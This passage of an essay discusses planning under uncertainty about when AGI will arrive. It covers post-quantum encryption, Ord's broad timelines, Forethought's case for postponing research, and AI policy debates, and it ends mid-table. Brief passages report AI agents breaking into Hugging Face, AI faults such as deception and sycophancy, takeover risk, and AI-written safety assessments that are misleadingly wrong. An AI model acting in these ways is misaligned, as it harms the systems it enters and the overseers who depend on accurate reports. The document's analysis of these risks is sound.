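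An organisation can use Michele Mosca's inequality to check whether it is already late to replace its encryption. Let *x* be the number of years its information must stay secret, *y* the number of years it needs to replace its encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some of its secrets will come out too early.

The sum matters because an eavesdropper can copy encrypted messages today and decrypt them once the encryption fails. Lynn (2026), in *What's With The Sudden Sense Of Urgency About 'Q-Day'?*, reports security executives' warnings about these "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. For example, a hospital might have to keep each record secret for 10 years and need 8 years to replace its encryption. If the old encryption failed in 15 years, any record sent with it more than five years from now would still be sensitive. The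 hospital would expose three years' worth of records if it started the replacement now, and six years' worth if it started three years late. Replacing the encryption afterwards wouldn't protect those records, because the eavesdropper would already have copies.

Nobody can tell the hospital what *z* is, but experts have given probabilities. Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 of them for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* and reported a 28% to 49% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within 10 years, and 51% to 70% within 15. The previous edition (Mosca and Piani, 2024), published fifteen months earlier, gave about 19% to 34% for 10 years. The experts choose ranges of likelihood, and the low and high figures come from reading those ranges cautiously or generously. Mosca runs a quantum security company, so he has an interest in the subject. An organisation that would act on a 4% chance can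 ignore the differences between these estimates, but they matter to one that needs a 40% chance, because the latest ten-year range extends from below 40% to above it.

The threat grew from an unexpected source in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing their unreleased AI models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

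The two laboratories had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now, but moved the work up to the first half of 2027. TechRadar's *The quantum countdown*, published in August, lists target dates of 2029 for Google, 2034 for the G7 countries and 2035 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Officials have said there is no immediate and widespread threat, and the laboratories have kept the details secret, so outsiders can't tell how much sooner the old encryption might fail.

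Mosca's inequality applies whether a quantum computer or an AI system breaks the encryption. Companies have post-quantum standards to switch to because the American standards agency NIST asked for proposals in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. If cryptographers had waited to agree on when quantum computers would arrive, they would probably be starting that work now.

The comparison with advanced AI is weaker for the preparation itself. Mathematicians have known since 1994 how a quantum computer would attack the old encryption, so they could design replacements and invite others to try to break them. Nobody has a tested, ready-to-use method of controlling a superintelligence. The encryption case is good evidence that people can prepare sensibly for an event with an unknown date, but it doesn't show that a useful preparation exists for every such event.

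### No alarm that everyone will recognise

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that people waiting for a clear sign that AGI is close will not get one. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought people hesitate for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but people can leave without embarrassment when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

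He expected people to argue about every sign of AGI. When a computer beat the world chess champion, for example, researchers learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels, which will always be hard because laboratories pay them to solve hard problems. Even the people closest to a discovery can misjudge it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he ran the first one.

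Yudkowsky also described a panel of well-known researchers who mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers: a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80% or 90% on a reading test that requires common sense. The best score on that test was then between 50% and 60%, and within months a program had reached about 70%. This didn't disprove the prediction, but the panel's hesitation suggested to Yudkowsky that their confidence about the distant future didn't come from a worked-out model of progress.

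He has kept to this view. The website for his later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a page titled *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* It points out that when Leo Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he couldn't have added that the first would be ready in six years. The page concludes that people must "act from a position of uncertainty, or we won't act at all".

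The reaction to the Riemann proof supports Yudkowsky's main prediction, since he took it as a danger sign and others did not. His prediction that people would be too embarrassed to say AGI was even ten years away until very near the end has held up less well. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites a January 2025 statement by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. This suggests either that the embarrassment faded earlier than Yudkowsky expected or that the end was already near.

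An alarm doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. Most fire alarms go off when there is no fire, and people leave because they have practised leaving. A company could decide now that a particular test result will make it stop and check its models, even if nobody agrees on what the result means for AGI. Yudkowsky's argument counts against waiting for a consensus to form by itself, but it is much weaker against people who have already agreed on a signal and how to respond to it.

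### Planning for a wide spread of dates

In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord says people should stop trying to decide whether AI timelines are short or long. Informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. Many of them also have wide ranges themselves, which you can't see when they give a single date.

Ord's best example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whom many people associate with very early dates. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own 80% range is wider, with transformative AI arriving between 3 and 100 years from now.

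Ord then groups Kokotajlo's probabilities by American presidential term: 28% for the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later terms. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would be wrong almost two times in three.

Ord fears that some ministers will treat this uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. He also fears that others will wait for the uncertainty to clear, which he thinks is very unlikely to happen before it is too late for anything but hurried responses.

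Ord applies the same reasoning to his own work. A book takes about five years to write, publish and be read widely enough to have much effect. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner, so a new book keeps about 80% of its value. He once thought there was no time for another book and now considers that a mistake. When someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI.

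Plans for later dates also have to allow for a different world. By 2035, the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, other companies may lead in AI, and the technology may have changed. Ord is therefore wary of plans that depend on pleasing whoever is in charge now.

Some people who accept broad timelines reply that most effort should still go to preparing for AGI to arrive early. The world would be least prepared if AGI came soon, and few people are working on the problem, so each can make more difference. Detailed plans are also easier to make for a world much like the present one. Work done for an early arrival often remains useful if AGI comes late, but a ten-year project is of little use if AGI comes in two years. The reply is especially strong for someone who thinks there is an even chance that AI will completely take over AI research within five years.

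Ord agrees with part of this. He thinks governments, universities and charities do too little to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI, but that the people who already specialise in AI risk may be betting on it too heavily. He told Wiblin in a July interview that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He proposes that individuals specialise in different periods, so that they don't all make the same bet.

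Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045 to estimate where effort would do the most good. If people avoid an AI takeover, Forethought expects the future to be 30% to 50% better in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. At the top of that range, reducing the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case would do as much good as reducing it by 1 point in the 2035 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once may achieve the larger reduction, but that funders probably can't, because it takes years to find and train enough people to spend large sums well.

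Delay also lets resources grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow to between two and six times their 2027 level by 2035. But Forethought calls the note rough, and its results depend on debatable judgements, such as how much worse the future would be if China had more influence over it. The note gives good reason to doubt that early dates always deserve most of the effort, but it is too imprecise to use for dividing a budget.

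### Invented numbers

Nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to calculate *p*, so a figure such as 10% or 60% is a guess. Critics object that writing the guess as a percentage makes it look like a measurement, and that multiplying it by other guesses compounds the problem. Under deep uncertainty, people may not agree on what they are assigning a probability to.

If the other figures are right, the £1 billion preparation is worth funding at any *p* above 4%, so a minister doesn't need a precise estimate to choose it. A minister who declines to estimate *p* still has to decide, and refusing to spend the money makes sense only if *p* is below 4%. The £10 billion decision depends much more on the estimate. AI researchers have given dates decades apart when surveys worded the question differently, and shifts of that size could easily move *p* across 40%.

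The objection is strongest against the figures the example assumed. If preparation prevented only 5% of the £50 billion loss instead of half, it would be worth 2.5*p* billion pounds, and the break-even probability for the £1 billion version would rise from 4% to 40%. Someone who wants a particular result can usually get it by adjusting the preparation's assumed effectiveness. The example therefore holds only where there is independent evidence of effectiveness, such as a trial on present systems. For many proposals about superintelligence, effectiveness is as uncertain as the date.

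### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The same arithmetic can justify almost any spending if the possible loss is large enough. If the loss in the example were a trillion times larger, the break-even probability for a £1 billion preparation would fall from 4% to 4 in 100 trillion. Nobody can tell whether a real probability is above or below such a figure, so spending decisions would depend on who described the largest disaster.

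Yudkowsky named an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks a passer-by for their wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a magical reward. However unlikely the passer-by thinks this is, the stranger can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by should keep the wallet, but there is no agreement on why. One proposal is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, but then a person could ignore a serious danger by dividing it into many small ones. Another is to limit how much any outcome can count, but then further deaths would hardly matter beyond some point.

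This objection doesn't apply to the example, which uses a limited loss and a probability of at least 4%. People who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% aren't relying on a tiny chance either, though their estimate may be wrong.

One person's chance of making a difference is much smaller. If 1,000 researchers together reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%, each would have reduced it by 1 in 100,000 on average. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, thinks small chances of making a difference, like these, shouldn't worry anyone. People don't usually think it absurd to enter a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning if the prize is large enough to make it a good bet. They also vote, fight in wars and campaign for policies that might make nuclear war less likely.

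Greenblatt's comparison works for the AI researchers even without counting future generations. If 1,000 researchers together reduced the chance that eight billion people will die by one percentage point, each researcher's share would be a reduction of 1 in 100,000, which is equivalent to saving 80,000 lives on average. But someone first has to show that the researchers would reduce the risk by that much. The objection applies again if the only support for a project is that nobody can prove its chance of success is zero.

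### When an action could make things worse

The example so far assumes that preparation either helps or does nothing, but it might also do harm. Suppose it has a 60% chance of reducing the loss by £25 billion and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount. Its average benefit is then only £5*p* billion, and the break-even probability at a cost of £1 billion rises from 4% to 20%. If help and harm are equally likely, the average benefit is zero even if the accident is certain. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for not knowing whether an action will do more good than harm.

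It is realistic to worry that acting early on AI could backfire. In his essay for Forethought, Ord says that American controls on chip exports may have backfired by 2035, because China will have had 13 years and a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Ord told Wiblin that he favours a moratorium on superintelligence, but accepted that it could provoke a backlash, let companies accumulate computing power, or leave many of them just below the limit and ready to race when it ended. Critics also say that people who founded AI laboratories to put careful developers in the lead have sped up the race.

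Adopting new encryption can also do harm. In 2022 researchers broke a candidate for post-quantum encryption in about an hour on an ordinary computer, so a company that had relied on it alone would have been less safe than before. Engineers often reduce this danger by using old and new encryption together, so an attacker must break both. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes agility, the ability to change methods quickly, as the real measure of readiness, rather than faith in any single method.

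This objection to expected-value reasoning damages the example more than the others do. The government can't answer it with a better estimate of when AGI will arrive, because a preparation that is as likely to harm as to help isn't worthwhile at any value of *p*. The example still holds for steps that people can test on a small scale and reverse, such as a trial of a new inspection method, but it holds for a large, irreversible policy only if there is a good reason to expect more help than harm.

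### Whether work on timelines is overrated

A person can accept everything in the example and still think people spend too much time estimating when AGI will arrive. Surveys have already established that many experts take the possibility of AGI this century seriously, and another survey is unlikely to persuade people who remain unconvinced. Most sensible steps, such as testing new models and bringing competent people into government, are the same whether AGI is 10 or 25 years away.

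Predicting AI progress correctly may also help less than people expect. In 2020, some of OpenAI's policy staff were confident that AI would become much better at producing language and images within two years. They were right, but the prediction helped them only a little, because they still had to study each system once it existed and persuade others to pay attention.

The value-of-information calculation supports this objection for cheap preparations. If the £1 billion is worth spending whatever the value of *p*, a study that moves *p* from 10% to 60% doesn't change the decision, and the researchers could have done something more useful.

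The calculation counts against the objection when a project is expensive and slow. A funder might consider a technology that would take 20 years to develop and would be useful only if AGI had not yet arrived. If the chance of AGI within 20 years is 90%, the technology has a 10% chance of being ready in time. If the chance of AGI is 40%, the technology's chance rises to 60%. The funder could reasonably reject the project on the first estimate and fund it on the second.

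## Which long-range questions can wait

A funder who has to accept or reject a 20-year project this year needs an estimate of when AGI will arrive. Many other long-range questions don't yet affect a decision like this, and in a few years better AI may help researchers answer them with much less effort. These questions can wait until a decision depends on them, so someone can agree that long-range questions matter and still want to put most of them off.

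*Which questions can't we punt?* makes a detailed case for putting off, or "punting", some long-range questions. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, posted the essay in February 2026 for people who work on AI strategy, the study of how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI.

### The case for postponing

Like near-term advocates, Vaintrob and colleagues start from the premise that attention is limited, because people don't have time to study every open question about AI strategy. They argue that AI will at some point greatly increase how much research people can do, and that more people will take an interest too. An hour of work today will then add very little compared with all the later work, unless it has already helped with an earlier decision or made the later research start sooner or go better. So researchers should concentrate on what people need to know before that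 point, even if other questions matter more in the end.

The argument also assumes that AI will advance fairly continuously, with small upheavals before large ones. If a superintelligence appeared suddenly, there would be no time for weaker AI to help people prepare for it.

Vaintrob and colleagues place the turning point a month or two after the world's capacity for this research reaches 100 times its present level, which gives the new capacity time to produce something. They guess that this is about 5 years away (around 2031), with a range of 1.5 to 15 years (late 2027 to 2041). They give no calculation for this guess. A hundredfold rise would be far larger than the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic, though the two don't measure the same thing.

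### What they would keep

Vaintrob and colleagues would continue work on only some of the three long-standing questions about advanced AI. They would keep studying when AGI will arrive, including which abilities AI will gain first and how fast, because almost every other plan depends on the answer. They would postpone much of the work on controlling a superintelligence. On the question of who will benefit, they would work now on the risk that a company or a government gains too much power, since that might happen within a few years, and leave the division of distant galaxies for later.

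They make similar divisions within other subjects:

| Subject | Postpone | Work on now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI that could lead on to later ones |
| Safety | Plans for governments to align a superintelligence | Dangers from AI short of superintelligence |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Nearer-term coups, and precedents that affect later ones |
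| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Basic concepts and a limited survey of what might happen |
| Deals with AI systems | Exactly which goals would make a misaligned AI accept a deal | Whether AI that can make deals will arrive before people need them |
| AI welfare | How companies should respond to different things an AI reports about itself | Which systems might deserve moral concern, and when |

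In these subjects, Vaintrob and colleagues would assume that a question can wait unless someone gives a reason it can't. They still recommend a quick first attempt at most postponed questions, in case they have misjudged what can wait. It also helps to ask whether a problem might arrive early, and whether people will later regret not having built support for a solution. Vaintrob and colleagues accept that working directly on superintelligence could be reasonable for someone with different views about how AI will develop.

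They make an exception for some very abstract questions, such as what kind of thing an AI system is and whether one made of many smaller systems counts as a single agent. AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can invent good new ones. If so, a better concept that a person develops in 2027 could stay useful long after AI has taken over the rest of the research.

### Dividing 100 hours

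In a comment on the essay, Ord agreed that this was an important consideration, but he thought it should affect how much time a question gets rather than rule any question out. If there is a 50% chance that later researchers will do over 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that they will add almost nothing, then work today keeps less than 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second. On average, it is worth about half as much as it would be if no later work were coming.

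Halving the value of a late-stage question often won't change which question a person should choose. Their best project on a late-stage question may easily be more than twice as good as their best project on an early one, especially if they know the subject well. But if the chance of later help is 90%, the late-stage project has to be about ten times as good to be the better choice.

Ord then asked how a whole field should divide its time. He assumed logarithmic returns, which means that going from 10 hours to 20 adds as much as going from 100 to 200. The value of one more hour is then inversely proportional to the hours already spent. Let *x* be the hours spent on a question and *q* the chance that later work will not make them unnecessary. For equally important questions, another hour is worth *q*/*x*. The best division makes *q*/*x* the same for every question, since otherwise moving an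 hour from one question to another would help. Each question should therefore get hours in proportion to its *q*.

For example, a group might have 100 hours for three equally important questions that nobody has studied, with chances of 0%, 50% and 90% that later work will make today's needless:

| Chance of becoming needless | *q* | Hours | Value of one more hour (*q*/*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 62.5 | 0.016 |
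| 50% | 0.5 | 31.25 | 0.016 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 6.25 | 0.016 |

The values of *q* add up to 1.6, so each question gets 100 × *q*/1.6 hours. More than a third of the time goes to the two questions that may well turn out not to have needed it. If the third question were ten times as important as the others, the three questions would get 40, 20 and 40 hours.

The proportions apply to everyone's work combined. If other people had already spent 50 hours on the first question, the total would be 150 hours, and the first question's share would be 93.75 hours. The group should then add only 43.75 hours to it and put more into the other two.

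Ord pointed out that his model allows only for overwhelming help from later researchers or almost none, and he wasn't sure how best to relax that assumption. In an intermediate case, where later researchers did four times as much work as people had already done, an hour today would keep about a fifth of its value. The model also assumes logarithmic returns, which make the first minutes on an untouched question extremely valuable, so it always gives every question some time. But 6.25 hours may not be enough to learn the background to a hard question, and a small group might do better to leave it to someone else.

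### If the help comes late

The result depends heavily on how likely the later help is, and the two sides disagreed about that. Ord thought that few questions should be given a probability above 90%. AI might become good at engineering well before it is good at philosophy. The laboratory with the best AI might not use it for this research, or might not let outsiders use it. People might also need the answer earlier than they expected, because an idea takes time to spread.

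Owen Cotton-Barratt, who developed the essay's ideas with Vaintrob, replied that figures above 90% are often reasonable because some problems will come up only after so much progress that answering them has become very easy. He compared this to someone before the Industrial Revolution predicting that people would have far more capacity to think about space by the time anyone went to the Moon. In the example above, raising the chance that the third question becomes needless from 90% to 99% would cut the time spent on it from 6.25 hours to about 40 minutes.

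Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's arithmetic but had another objection. Work on a deferrable question is useful mainly in worlds where AI help comes too late, so researchers should picture those worlds and ask what would help there. He thought they would probably be worse than the others, but he wasn't sure whether people today could do more good in them or less. If an hour on the 50% question would do twice as much good in those worlds as an hour on the first question, the two should get equal time. If it would do half as much good, the 50% question should get only a quarter as much time as the first.

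Ord agreed that this was the right way to calculate it. It also affects the work itself, because a plan for a world without good AI advice can't rely on that advice. Both thought it could be worth trying to make the advice arrive in time.

### Choices that later AI can't remake

Forethought had already published an argument against leaving too much to later AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers a decade in which AI drives a century's worth of technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept, in some cases, the possible objection that people need to prepare only by learning to align AI, because an aligned superintelligence could then solve everything else. They see limited value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster, and they would mostly postpone work on nanotechnology.

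But some problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence could perhaps work out how to restore the balance of power, but the group would control it and would have no reason to use it for that.

Other opportunities to act disappear even if the problem comes late. In principle, the United States and China could agree now that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. While the winner is uncertain, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to share, even if better AI could by then write a better agreement.

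Another obstacle is that AI can't shorten some delays. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may take office well before then. They will also rely partly on what they already know, and may not learn fast enough once events speed up.

The two pieces conflict less than they seem to, because these examples are mostly about actions and *Which questions can't we punt?* is about research. Vaintrob and colleagues also still include questions about which early choices will be hard to reverse. The disagreement is clearer on space governance, which they expect to come after the early period. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027 and noted that the last significant one had lasted almost 60 years.

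A study that Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter summarised in October 2026 gives another reason to look at space early. It examines whether the first country to build a large industry in space could shut others out by shooting down their rockets at launch. Setting up the interceptors would cost an estimated $150 billion to $390 billion, which the United States could afford. The study estimates about an 85% chance that a lead in space becomes big but recoverable, and about a 5% chance that shutting others out leads to complete domination. These are judgements about something that has never happened. Still, a question about rocket launches could need an answer long before one about galaxies, though both belong to space governance.

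### Whether people could check the answers

Putting a question off saves effort only if people can trust the answer they get later. For some safety problems, they already have good reason to trust it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in AI models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and kept improving its results on safety tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

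Eight hours is short for a research project, so the comparison doesn't show what those researchers could have done in a month. But Chen and colleagues also found that giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results. A researcher who plans to spend next year on a fault that existing tests can measure should consider leaving it to AI.

Unlike the agents' task, many questions about advanced AI don't come with a score to aim for. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates experiments from conceptual research into what an aligned AI would be like and how anyone could measure it. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to take over the experiments first, because they need similar abilities to ordinary AI research. Conceptual research is harder to automate because nothing reliably shows whether it is making progress. The prospect of automated experiments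 therefore makes it more urgent for people to decide what the experiments should measure.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that AI could produce convincing safety assessments that are disastrously wrong, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. People might then release a dangerous system because they couldn't spot the mistakes. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that economic pressure will help solve the problem of checking AI's work in other sciences, but perhaps too late for alignment. In that case, later AI could increase the amount of research a hundredfold without making a trustworthy answer any easier to get.

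There may also be questions that people should answer for themselves, however good AI becomes. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* asks for a principled way to identify such questions. How to share the benefits of AI is a likely example. AI could estimate how each option would affect incomes, but people would still have to choose between the results.

### If AGI is far off

Someone who expects AGI in 2060 can postpone more of the questions that arise only with AGI. But if AI progress is slow, the hundredfold increase in research will probably come later too, and people will have to make more of their decisions without it.

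Some of the problems that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe already exist in weaker forms, without AGI. A few companies control the leading models, and governments can use today's AI to watch their citizens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks who should be liable for harm that an AI agent causes, and how to trace an agent to its user. Those questions became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they can't wait for AGI, whenever it arrives.

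### What falls due first

Vaintrob and colleagues acknowledge that waiting will always bring more and better AI research, even in the middle of very rapid progress. Since that is always a reason to wait, only a deadline gives people a reason to stop waiting. A reader can therefore test any long-range question by asking what decision must be made before better AI research would make the question easy to answer.

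In this test, the deadline for an answer is the date of the decision minus the time people will need to understand the answer and act on it. If officials must decide something in 2030 and need two years to study it and agree, they need the answer by 2028. The next step is to estimate the chance that AI will be able to give a trustworthy answer to that question by then. If the chance is 30%, work on the question today keeps about 70% of its value under Ord's model. If no decision is due before AI can answer the question, a quick look is enough for now, with a date set to look again.

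Whether a long-range question can wait depends on what a person has to decide and when. An accountant choosing software this month can set aside the question of whether people can control a superintelligence, because none of their decisions depend on it. A laboratory that plans to let AI agents do its safety research next year has to decide before then how it will check their work. A student who starts a five-year course next autumn can wait until 2029 to choose a speciality if the first two years are general.

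## Laws and preparations made while the questions are open

Governments have to make some decisions about AI before anyone can answer the long-range questions, because companies keep building new systems. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described the difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, industries depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

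The motor car was one of Collingridge's examples. In the 1900s, a British Royal Commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. A government could have tarred every road in response and still had no answer to traffic jams or exhaust fumes. Collingridge wanted governments to prefer choices they could easily reverse and to keep looking for signs that they had chosen wrongly, rather than to try to forecast better.

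In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. A government may entrench rules that don't work if it acts too soon, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. Ziosi and colleagues see California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) as a partial solution. The law requires companies with the most capable, or "frontier", models to disclose evidence about risks, which legislators can use in writing later laws.

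### The "normal technology" debate

Much of the argument about how to make policy under this uncertainty concerns *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society slowly, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt a new technology. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, and to rely mainly on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence could backfire if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies would give those companies more control over the market.

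Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if research might still show that it is zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled whether it would. They argue that the risk of nuclear war is different because no measurement will settle it in advance. They class a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals as speculative. They also think estimates of its probability are too poorly grounded to guide policy, because there are no similar past events and no precise model.

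The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, rejected this distinction in a 2025 reply. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter at 40% or more. The project also thought it dangerous to set speculative risks aside, even if people could tell which risks were speculative. Like Alexander in his reply to Cowen, it cited the coronavirus. In early March 2020, some people dismissed forecasts of a pandemic because they rested on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China as inside it.

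The coronavirus example is a good argument against ignoring speculative risks, but the project acknowledged that Narayanan and Kapoor had not explicitly recommended ignoring them. They wanted research to reduce the uncertainty, which is also how astronomers responded to the asteroid. The disagreement is about what else to do before the research is finished, and it depends partly on timing. The project expected AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, which might be too soon for research to settle much. It added that even a crisis 50 years away can justify modest early steps, since people now wish that earlier generations had used antibiotics more sparingly.

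Both sides nevertheless support transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. In a joint statement later in 2025, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, they found substantial agreement on policy priorities. Because the two sides expect such different futures, the measures they both support would probably work in either one.

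Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026, after the journalist Derek Thompson challenged them. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted much of their economic argument but thought AI's dangers abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. They answered in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which gives three signs that an intervention is extraordinary:

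- It restricts people because of harm that nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

A measure that shows more of these signs should need a stronger case. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that governments could keep dangerous AI abilities from spreading, since anyone could download models only a few months behind the best. They would rather help hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their computer systems, and have laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work whether or not an attacker uses AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that the American government has been poor at such work, which needs money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies.

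Resilience is a better answer to misuse than to loss of control. A hospital can use AI to defend itself against criminals who use AI, but the AI Futures Project points out that this defense fails if the hospital's own systems have the wrong goals. Dispersing AI widely could also make a fast response harder. The project compares this to sanctions, which a government can tighten more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

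By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were taking one of the project's main concerns seriously enough to measure it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will regularly test whether AI can carry out open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so both findings could be right. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect human institutions to limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities do.

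### Writing laws for systems nobody has built

Dean Ball, the main writer of the American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, takes long-range forecasts seriously but is reluctant to base laws on them. He told Wiblin in December 2025 that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), he writes that he will sometimes let such a forecast affect his own decisions, but that he needs to be much more confident before recommending a costly law that could affect millions of people.

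Ball himself changed his mind in this way. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. He suspected that AI would soon create biological and hacking risks but wasn't sure when, or what form they would take. He publicly promised to reconsider if models learned to reflect, notice their mistakes and try another approach. OpenAI's o1 model did this in September 2024, and a year later Ball supported SB 53.

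Few people commit in advance to a signal that would change their view, and fewer keep to it. Ball recognised his signal within weeks of o1's appearance, but SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, more than 15 months after o1 appeared. If a serious attack had come in those months, California would have had no such law. A signal is useful only if it arrives early enough to leave time to put the response in place.

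In the meantime, Ball recommends "no regrets" measures that would be useful whether or not AI transforms society. He told 80,000 Hours he mainly worries that people will lock themselves into a bad arrangement and bring about the future they were trying to avoid. A commenter on his essay replied that waiting can lock people in too. Ball expects the politics of AI to become coarser and less connected to reality, so a sensible law that could pass now might fail later. This is a serious difficulty for his approach, because the evidence he is waiting for may come during a panic.

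Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a team that will shape its policy on frontier AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. This gives him a stake in the rules he writes about. He held most of these views before he took the job, including his opposition to pauses and bans, which he has stated on Hyperdimensional.

Another approach is to prepare the people who will have to write the laws. Leicht argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that detailed policies for superintelligence are premature, because nobody knows enough about such systems and few voters would support strong measures yet. He expects knowledge and public support to grow once human-level AI is in wide use, but by then job losses and international tension may have left governments unable to think clearly. He proposes working now to ease those disruptions and to bring people who understand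 AI into government.

Leicht's plan assumes that years will pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, and he says it doesn't suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. *Radical Optionality* assumes only that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years. Building a government's ability to oversee it will take years, so the work has to begin before anyone knows whether transformative AI will arrive that soon.

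### Which laws need a long-range answer

Macgillivray (2024), in *What We Don’t Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, advised governments to avoid rules that work only if one forecast is right. A leading model then cost over $100 million to build from scratch, yet one team had adapted an existing model for $300 and claimed results not far below the best. A law written for a few giant companies would fail if the $300 method won. Existing laws and bills differ a good deal in how much they assume:

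| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it assumes about future AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Applies from 2 December 2026 | Nothing |
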